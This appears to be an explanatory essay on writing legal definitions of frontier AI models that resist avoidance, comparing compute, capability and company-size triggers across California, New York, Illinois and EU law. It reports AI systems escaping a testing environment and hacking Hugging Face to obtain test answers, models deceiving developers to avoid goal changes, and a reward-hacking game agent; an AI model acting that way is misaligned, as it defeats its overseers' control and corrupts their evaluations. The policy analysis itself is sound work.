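# How to write legal definitions of AI systems that cannot be avoided by dropping a feature or splitting the system

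## What a definition in an AI rule does, and two ways to avoid it

A statutory definition is the passage in a law that settles what one of the law's terms covers. It imposes no duty itself, but other provisions use the term to impose duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces as enacted, requires every "large frontier developer" to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. That term depends on a series of other definitions. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a foundation model is an AI model with three further properties. If a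 company or its model falls outside any one of these definitions, the company avoids every duty that depends on that definition.

The definition of "frontier model" also limits incident reporting. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but every kind of incident on California's list involves a frontier model. If a model just below the threshold helped someone build a weapon, the law would require no report. The legislature apparently wanted to soften this limit, because the law says developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. Read strictly, that sentence covers nothing, because a critical safety incident by definition involves a frontier model.

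Leaving the term undefined would be worse. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argues in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that companies would either overcomply out of caution or undercomply by mistake, and that the public would pay for litigation over who the rule binds.

### The technical terms

A model is a trained network, a very large collection of numbers (parameters, or weights) that training adjusts until inputs produce useful outputs. A system is the product people use, made of one or more models plus other software. That other software can be as little as a user interface, which the European Commission treats as a system component. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) is therefore typically a system containing at least one general-purpose model.

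Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. Laws write these figures as powers of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, and 10^25 is a tenth of that. Compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, which is why the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use it as a single measure instead of setting separate thresholds for model size and data. The Commission estimates that training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

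Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can give the new model much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), explicitly covered some distilled models. The legislature replaced that text in March 2026, and the current definition has no such clause.

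### The definitions that now apply, or soon will

Two European provisions and three American state laws matter most. The European provisions are *Article 3* and *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act. The other two state laws are New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315 (SB 315).

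| Law | Duties apply from | Category | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI model | The model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and fits into a variety of downstream products |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | "Any of" two conditions: "high impact capabilities", or a Commission decision that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Above 10^25 FLOP the law presumes the first |
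| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier model | A "foundation model" trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier model | The same test as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 for filing a disclosure statement; 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and audits | Frontier model | The same test as California |

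The likeness of the three state laws is no accident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes a common regulatory template that Illinois was the third state to adopt. That spares developers from complying with three different tests. It also means that a way round the California definition is very probably a way round the other two. For now the number of models at stake is small. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put it at a handful in mid-2026, and cited projections of about 30 models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. (Whether 10^26 is the right line is a separate question.)

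In all three states, the compute figure applies only to a model that is already a foundation model. The legislatures defined a foundation model as one that meets "all of the following" criteria. It must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output", and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A definition that applies only if a model meets every criterion is called a conjunctive definition. With compute, a frontier model must meet four criteria, and a model that fails any one of them falls outside the definition.

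None of the three statutes defines "broad", "generality" or "distinctive". The criteria also differ in who controls the evidence. An outsider with access to the finished model could test its adaptability, but what a developer designed the model for depends partly on the developer's intentions, and the developer writes the design documents. The criteria are still needed, because the compute figure alone would cover a weather model that used enough computing power, and the legislatures were not worried about weather models. But developers of other models can use the same wording to try to avoid the statutes.

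Article 51 of the EU Act has the opposite form. It is disjunctive, so it applies if a model meets any one of its criteria, and its compute figure is only a presumption. A model trained on less than 10^25 FLOP can still qualify through its capabilities. But Article 51 covers only general-purpose AI models, and Article 3(63), which defines them, is conjunctive, so a model must meet all of that definition's criteria before Article 51 can apply. The European Commission has made the Article 3(63) definition harder to avoid. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They allow exceptions for models that exceed the compute figure but have only narrow abilities, and for general models that fall below it. The guidelines do not bind developers, though the Commission will base its enforcement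 on them.

### Dropping a feature and dividing the system

Suppose a company wants to train a general assistant with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and do business in California. Its lawyers plan to avoid the state's definition by failing the criterion "designed for generality of output". The company trains the same network on the same data, but makes it answer only in computer code and describes it in every design document as a programming tool. The network can still find a flaw in a hospital's software and write a program that exploits it. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This is an example of feature-dropping, in which a developer fails one criterion but keeps most of the capability that the rule is aimed at.

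A court might reject the company's argument, since code can do many things and a judge could call that general output. But the company could still rely on the argument until the case ended. The same move would achieve less in Europe, because the Commission's guidelines count code as text.

A developer can also avoid a definition by decomposition, which means dividing a model, a training run, a system or a company into parts that each fall outside the definition. For example, a company plans a product that would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train as a single model. It instead trains three models, one for biology, one for software and one for everything else, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP for each. It puts them behind one chat window, and a small program passes each question to the right model, so customers see one product. But the state laws apply to individual models, and each of these was trained with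 half the threshold amount of compute. The example assumes that the three models together perform nearly as well as the single model would, which will not always be true.

### When leaving something out is compliance

Neither company would be avoiding the rule if its change had removed the danger. A rule on dangerous models is meant to make developers build less dangerous ones, so a developer who removes the hazardous part to escape the rule has done what the lawmaker wanted.

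The European Commission gives a clean case. A developer uses 10^24 FLOP, ten times the guideline figure, to train a model for transcribing speech. The model generates text, so by the numbers it is general-purpose. If transcription is all that it does competently, the Commission regards it as outside the category. The rule is about generality and this model has none, so nothing has slipped through. Now suppose that the "transcription" model also gives competent answers to spoken questions about chemistry. The label and the compute are the same, and this time a general model is hiding behind a narrow description. (On the Commission's reading it would be in scope, because the exception depends on what the model can do.)

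The test for a suspected gap is therefore whether dropping the feature also removed the danger. This is easy to overlook with SB 53, because its definition of a frontier model doesn't mention danger. If a developer removes virology from the training data and the resulting model can't help anyone make a pathogen, the model is safer, but it is still a frontier model and all the same duties apply. The company with the code-only assistant didn't remove any of the danger, yet it can argue that it is exempt.

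Some cases are hard to classify. A developer who stops training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP may simply have built a weaker model, in which case the threshold has worked as designed, even if the developer chose that figure to stay under it. Another developer may stop at the same figure but recover the lost capability by distilling a stronger model. Both wanted to stay under the threshold, so motive doesn't distinguish them. A design change can also address only one of the three kinds of danger California lists: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks committed without human oversight, and escape from human control.

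### False figures are a different problem

The conduct described so far is lawful, or at least arguably so. Tax lawyers call this avoidance, as opposed to evasion, which is unlawful. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^25 is evading the rule, assuming the model meets the other criteria. It is a frontier developer whatever it reports, and it breaks the law each time it skips a duty. A better definition would not help, because the existing one already covers the model. The remedy is evidence and enforcement: records, audits, protection for employees who speak up, and penalties.

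The state laws do some of this. All three prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A false compute figure is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk, so this ban may not cover the false statement that matters most to the definition. New York's act could cover it through a second provision, which requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and allows a penalty of $1,000 for each day that false information in it goes uncorrected. The basic contents are names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the state office that receives the filing may require more, and could presumably ask for training compute.

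### Why proxies invite avoidance

Lawmakers use compute because nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and others can check it afterwards. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A proxy is something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what it is meant to address. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with nested proxies are particularly prone to "becoming untethered from their original purpose".

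Compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability when training methods improve or computing gets cheaper. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Capability is an unreliable measure of risk when a model is very good at something harmless, such as chess. A developer who wants to escape the rule needs only one of these mismatches, and can often increase it on purpose. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

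The Institute calls the resulting failure governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The idea comes from technical AI safety. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a program that scored well would also win. The program instead learned to score more by circling endlessly through the same bonuses. Researchers distinguish the ideal specification (win the race), the design specification (collect points) and the revealed specification (what the program actually does). In law these correspond to a rule's purpose, its text, and its effect once people interpret and enforce it. A rule is misspecified when its effect fails to serve its purpose.

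A definition can fail by being underinclusive, which means it misses conduct the rule was meant to cover. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then fielded missiles that left their orbital path before completing a full circuit. This is a nearly pure case of feature-dropping, because completing the orbit would not have made the missiles more dangerous. American export controls on supercomputers failed in a way closer to decomposition. In 1991 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second, and the government raised it six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million. By the late 1990s anyone could link ordinary uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but controls based on the old metric remained until 2006. Much of that failure did not depend on clever evasion, because the technology had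 changed and the threshold no longer meant much.

A rule can also be overinclusive, meaning that it covers cases outside its purpose. Nevada's 2011 statute on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without active human intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this definition included cars with automatic collision avoidance, a common feature of new models that year, and the legislature had to repeal the law and pass a more detailed definition.

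It is tolerable for a definition to cover some safe systems and miss some dangerous ones. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whom the Institute cites, pointed out that "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. A compute threshold makes a similar trade-off, but AI developers, unlike drivers, can change how the measured number relates to the danger. For example, by distilling a stronger model, a developer can produce a model that is more dangerous than its training compute suggests.

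## Choosing what triggers the rule: training compute, capability or the size of the company

The drafter first chooses the rule's trigger, the fact about a model or its developer that makes the duties apply. Both the developer and the regulator have to be able to establish this fact. Existing laws and proposals use a model's training compute, its capabilities, or the size of the company that built it.

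Each trigger gives a developer something different to change, and the relevant facts come to light at different times.

| Trigger | What it measures | When people can know it | Who can check it | How cheaply a developer can stay under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The resources that went into the model, as a proxy for capability | Roughly before training, accurately afterwards | Auditors and, in part, the companies that rent out chips | Cheaply, if better methods can replace compute |
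| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Partly during training, mostly after it, sometimes only after release | Anyone with good tests and enough access to the model | Cheaply, if the developer chooses and runs the tests |
| Size of the developer | Revenue, or spending on AI research or compute | Before training, from the previous year's accounts | Accountants and tax authorities | At some cost, because the developer must stay small or split itself up |

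### The case for compute

Compute looked like the natural trigger when lawmakers began writing frontier AI rules, and the reasons for using it still matter. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues give six in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Compute is an objective quantity that developers can estimate in advance and others can check later. Nobody can train a model without it, and models generally perform better when developers use more of it. A training run near the frontier also costs millions of dollars, so a compute threshold spares universities and small companies.

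The link between training compute and performance is based on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve more erratically, and fine-tuning can add a lot of ability with little compute, but Pistillo and colleagues still consider training compute a reasonable way to estimate what a model will be able to do.

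A major advantage of using training compute as the trigger is that the rule can apply before training begins, because a company planning a very large training run has to commit chips and money to it in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore proposes that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The study adds that the companies supplying the computing power might be able to confirm how much a customer used without seeing any trade secrets.

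None of these writers treats compute as a measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), recommend it as an initial filter. The threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look, and the results of that closer look should determine which safeguards the developer needs. Pistillo and colleagues take the same view. (Heim is an author of all three works, so their agreement is less telling than it seems.)

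The state legislatures did not follow this advice. Their laws do not require anyone to assess the capabilities of a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The EU comes closer, because its compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities.

### How models outgrew the measure

Sara Hooker, then head of a research lab at the AI company Cohere, warned in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. She noted, for example, that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters released a year earlier, in 2023. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because the change she described soon went much further.

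In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering. Such models tend to do better the longer they work on a question, so a developer can increase capability by using more inference compute, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A threshold for training compute doesn't count inference compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1 that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

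Nicholas Caputo argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that lawmakers wrote frontier AI laws expecting companies to keep improving their models by scaling up pretraining, which gave regulators a bottleneck to watch. If companies find other ways to improve models, in his view, regulators need other bottlenecks, and more transparency while they look for them.

Training has also become more efficient. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about two and a half years. A developer can therefore wait and build a model as dangerous as the ones the legislature meant to cover, while staying under a fixed threshold.

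Erben and colleagues support compute thresholds in their Joint Research Centre study, but they acknowledge that pretraining compute is now less closely correlated with capability. They say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. They also had little evidence to work with, because the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training.

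AI research done by AI makes the matter harder still. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the second model because of where its design came from, and whether the answer should change if human researchers contributed much of the idea. They don't think such questions are unanswerable, only that a statute would have to answer a great many of them in detail. (How to count compute in the more ordinary cases is a subject of its own.)

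### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until late 2026 this debate relied heavily on outsiders' estimates, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates had typically been too high.

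*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that some of the company's models were trained with well under 10^26 FLOPs, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could therefore miss capable models. McCandlish wanted regulators to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

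A company could make a total look small by leaving out the later stages of training, so it matters what the figure includes. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes post-training, the stages after pretraining. A commenter there guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26.

If Anthropic counts compute roughly as the statutes do, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California's law. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one model was above the threshold, and a company needs only one to qualify. But it would have no duty to report a disaster involving one of the models below the threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its compute down to escape the law. This makes the disclosure a stronger objection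 to the threshold, because it means a leading developer's models can fall below it without any attempt to avoid the law.

In 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to a California Assembly briefing, they were trying to obtain the answers to the test. SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

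According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the compute threshold alone. McCandlish also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so this explanation must rest on someone else's findings, probably those of the state review behind the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The threshold may not have been the only obstacle. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a website can happen without hurting anyone. If that condition excluded the incident, a lower compute threshold would not have brought it under the rules.

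### Why not use capability itself?

Since compute is an uncertain guide to capability, a legislature could instead write a rule for any model that can, for example, give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. The rule would cover even a small model like o1-mini as soon as it had that ability, and a developer could avoid the rule only by leaving the ability out.

If capability triggers the rule, the developer finds out late whether the rule applies. Pistillo and colleagues give an example from the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that marks answers only right or wrong hides gradual progress. But a regulator often cares about whether a system succeeds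 or fails, because a cyberattack that almost works, for example, does no damage. The version that works may still come as a surprise.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge while a model is still in training, when they are hardest to measure. They also doubt that anyone yet knows which properties a statute should name. Some experiments suggest that advanced models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers disagree about whether these results predict behaviour outside the laboratory. A law that applied only once researchers agreed would start too late to help produce the evidence.

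METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

A pure capability trigger would also give developers a reason not to look. If duties begin when tests reveal a dangerous ability, the company that tests least has the fewest duties. Some other trigger therefore has to impose the duty to test. (The wording of the tests is a separate problem.)

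Pretraining loss might serve as a compromise. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a stronger model, and a developer knows it as soon as pretraining ends. Unlike a compute figure, it falls when algorithms improve. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could keep its loss above a legal limit and make up the lost capability at that stage.

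### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer itself the main trigger. A company would come under the rules if, for example, its annual spending on AI research or on compute passed a certain amount. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their products are risky and change too quickly for legislators to list. In mid-2025 frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms making them.

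A trigger based on company size avoids many of the problems with compute and capability triggers. Changing its training methods doesn't take a company outside the rule. The company knows whether the rule applies before it trains anything, and an official can check its size in its accounts. The rule can also impose duties that aren't tied to any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems.

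The Anthropic disclosure strengthens this case. A single training run may now be fairly cheap, but finding the method that made it so can take many experiments, and a spending test counts the cost of them all. Kaplan, too, still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the final runs used less of it than outsiders had assumed.

California also uses company size, but only to exempt developers from the stricter duties, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme would use it to bring developers in, however little compute their models used. The California Assembly's privacy committee added a $100 million revenue test to the SB 53 bill to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and kept the compute test beside it. By September 2025, according to a later California Assembly (2025) analysis, legislators had raised the figure to $500 million and excluded foundation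 models below the compute threshold, both to meet opponents' objections.

Revenue and spending tests can classify the same company differently. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue would not be a large frontier developer under California's law, even if it trained the most powerful model in the world. A spending test would cover it, which makes spending the better choice for a rule about dangerous research.

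Any test based on company size will miss a small company with a strong model. The California legislature acknowledged this in a finding in SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may then need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that frontier development costs too much for small firms. That was a good answer in 2025, but it weakens as training gets cheaper. A small firm that can copy a published method or distil a larger company's model doesn't have to repeat the expensive research.

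A spending threshold could also cover large companies with harmless models, such as a bank that spends a fortune on software to detect fraud or a retailer that does the same to recommend shoes. Counting only spending on general-purpose models would exclude them, but the statute would then have to define a general-purpose model, and developers could again argue about words like "generality". That argument would matter less than it does in California, because a company that spends billions on general AI could not easily describe all of it as spending on one product.

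Legislators could also rank companies instead of setting a fixed threshold. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI labs may devote to AI that improves itself. The rule would always cover five labs, and legislators wouldn't have to update it as the ranking changed. But the sixth lab would be exempt however dangerous its work became, and someone would have to decide what "fastest-moving" means.

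The choice is still open in California. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

### Should the line be at 10^25 or 10^26?

A legislature that keeps a compute threshold still has to choose a number, and the leading proposals differ on whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for the models of large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

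Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold give a reason to raise it. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26, with the number of new models above each threshold growing every year. These estimates may be too high, because Anthropic's models used less compute than outsiders thought, and other companies' models may have too. Even so, a regulator with a few dozen staff could not examine 200 models closely.

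Erben and colleagues want to use training compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and they doubt that a compute threshold can track a fixed level of capability for long. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research that Pistillo and colleagues cite, so a threshold meant to produce a short list has to rise. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and raised as that record grows, would cover 14 to 16 new models each year.

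Anthropic is concerned that capable models already fall below 10^26 FLOP. A threshold meant to cover every model that can do a certain dangerous thing has to fall over time, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed. If training a model that can help a novice make a pathogen takes 10^26 FLOP today, it may take 10^25 in 2029. A model trained with that much compute would be nowhere near the top 20 by then, but it would help the novice just as much.

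So the right direction depends on whether a danger fades as better models appear. The danger of cyberattacks may fade somewhat, because defenders can use the newest models to find and fix the flaws that an older model would exploit. There is less reason to expect this for biological weapons, since someone else having a better model does not protect people from infection.

The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a short list suits that relative standard. California defines catastrophic risk by the harm that could result, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction. An older model can still meet that description after a stronger one comes out, so Anthropic's lower figure suits California's purpose better.

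Lowering the threshold would also cost less than the forecasts suggest, because Anthropic would apply it only to large developers. It would add many models but few companies. A company that already publishes a safety plan would have to extend it to more of its models. The expensive duties would be those that apply separately to every model, such as detailed testing, and a legislature could keep a higher threshold for these.

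### Matching triggers to duties

One law can use different triggers for different duties. Third Way, an American think tank, argues that the most pressing question is how to design a policy that captures the most worrying capabilities, and that a technically correct definition of a frontier model matters less. For each duty, a drafter can ask when it has to begin and what burden it would impose if it applied to a harmless model.

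Some duties have to apply before a model exists. Protecting secrets, giving employees a safe way to raise concerns and publishing a safety plan are permanent arrangements within a company, so they suit a trigger based on the company's size, preferably measured by its spending. A duty to give notice of a particular training run suits a trigger based on the compute planned for that run, which the developer has to work out anyway.

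A testing requirement needs a broad trigger, because its purpose is to find out which models are dangerous. A low compute threshold is enough, and the legislature can add a test of the developer's size if it wants to spare small firms. If a model turns out to be harmless, the developer has only paid for the tests. The Governor of California's recommendations of November 2026 call for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. That duty could not depend on a finding about the model's capabilities, because testing would have to start before anyone could make such a finding.

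The trigger for restricting a model's release or ordering it shut down should be a finding about what the model can do or has done. These measures can destroy a product, and training compute is poor evidence that they are justified. The finding comes late, but by then a low compute threshold will already have brought the model under examination.

A duty to report incidents hardly needs a proxy such as training compute or company size. Those proxies help predict which models might cause harm, and after an incident nobody has to predict it. The duty also requires very little of a developer until something goes wrong. The legislature could therefore apply it to every developer of a general-purpose model and focus on defining an incident. If the definition included any break-in by a developer's own model, the developer would have to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face, whatever the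 model's training compute.

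## Combining criteria so that omitting one is not enough

The drafter of a definition with several criteria must decide whether a system has to meet all of them, any one of them, or some number in between. That choice may come down to writing "and" or "or", and it determines how much a developer has to give up to escape the rule.

### The cost of escape

Suppose a legislature is worried about AI agents that could carry out cyberattacks. It writes three criteria: the agent keeps a memory between sessions, it can work for an hour without human approval, and it can find exploitable flaws in software. A developer has an agent that meets all three. Dropping the memory would cost 2% of the agent's performance, and adding regular approvals would cost 5%. Removing the ability to find flaws would cost 30%, because that ability is bound up with the agent's general skill at programming. (The numbers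 are invented. A real drafter will rarely know them, but can often guess the ranking.)

If the definition requires all three criteria, the agent has to fail only one to avoid it, so the developer will remove the memory and lose 2%. If the definition requires at least two, an agent without a memory is still covered, so the developer must also add the approvals and lose 7% in total. If any one criterion is enough, the agent has to fail all three, and the developer loses 37%.

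Suppose a definition applies to every system that meets at least k of n criteria. To escape it, a developer whose system meets all n must change the system to fail at least n − k + 1 of them, so that it meets no more than k − 1. The developer will choose the criteria that are easiest to fail. In an "all of" definition, k equals n, so failing one criterion is enough, however long the list is. Chip makers have escaped export controls this way. A longer "all of" list can even be easier to escape, because the developer has more criteria to choose from.

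The totals of 7% and 37% are based on adding the separate losses. But one change can sometimes make a system fail two criteria. A developer who trains a smaller model may fall below limits on both parameters and compute, so a "two of three" definition that contains both limits may be no harder to escape than an "all of" definition. One feature can also make up for the loss of another. An agent without a memory can still complete a long job in one session, so the loss from removing both memory and long sessions might be far more than 7%.

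Requiring only some of the criteria doesn't help much if most of them are easy to avoid. The 1994 US federal assault weapons ban covered a semiautomatic rifle with a detachable magazine if it had at least two of five listed features, such as a folding stock, a pistol grip or a bayonet mount. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by removing all but one of these features, which was easy because a rifle shoots just as well without a bayonet mount. The NRA (2016), a gun owners' association that opposes such bans, wrote that manufacturers were producing "compliant" rifles "almost from day one".

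### The cost in harmless systems

A definition that is harder to escape usually covers more harmless systems. Suppose that a harmless agent has a 30% chance of meeting the memory criterion, a 20% chance of meeting the one about working without approval, and a 10% chance of meeting the one about finding flaws, and that these chances are independent.

Out of 1,000 harmless agents, about 6 would meet all three criteria (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1), 98 would meet at least two, and 496 would meet at least one (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). Requiring any two criteria instead of all three would cover another 92 harmless agents, but it would raise the cost of escape from 2% to 7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on the duties. It probably is if developers only have to file a form, and probably isn't if each agent has to go through months of testing.

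The features are unlikely to be independent in practice, because advanced systems tend to have many advanced features. In the extreme case, every harmless agent that can find flaws can also work without approval, and every one that can work without approval also has a memory. "All three" would then cover 10% of harmless agents, "at least two" 20%, and "any one" 30%. "All three" would therefore cover 100 harmless agents out of 1,000 instead of 6, and a developer could still escape it for 2%. If the features never occurred together in harmless agents, "at least two" would cover none of them and would be clearly better than "all three". A drafter therefore needs to know how often real harmless products meet the criteria in combination as well as individually.

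### How California turned "or" into "and"

California's vetoed SB 1047 at first covered models that met any one of its criteria, but the final version covered only models that met all the criteria it listed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes both versions. The text that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance would be compared on common benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. If better algorithms let a developer reach that performance with a tenth of the compute, the bill would still cover the model.

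The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024), put the compute threshold at roughly ten times what any existing model had used, so this second criterion would have required developers to compare their models with one that nobody had built. The standard also stayed at the 2024 level, so more small models would have reached it every year. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, this was what worried the critics.

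The year in the performance criterion made a large difference. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, which analyses an earlier version of the bill, summarises the criterion without mentioning a year. A comparison with each year's new models would have excluded the small models, because the standard would have risen as the technology improved. But it would also have excluded any model that remained dangerous after better ones appeared.

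In June, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replaced the performance criterion with a cost condition. Under the new wording, shown alongside the old in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a model had to exceed 10^26 operations, and that much computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average market prices. Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report from the meeting where he announced the change, quotes the reason: "We're not looking to cover startups".

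The new condition made little difference at first. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so a model that met one criterion would generally meet the other. But computing gets cheaper. If its price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and a developer can train with up to that many without coming under the bill. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a LessWrong post, complained that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stronger. It cited rough estimates that 10^26 operations already cost $70 million or $110 million, depending on the chips. At the lower price, the effective threshold was already about 1.4 × 10^26.

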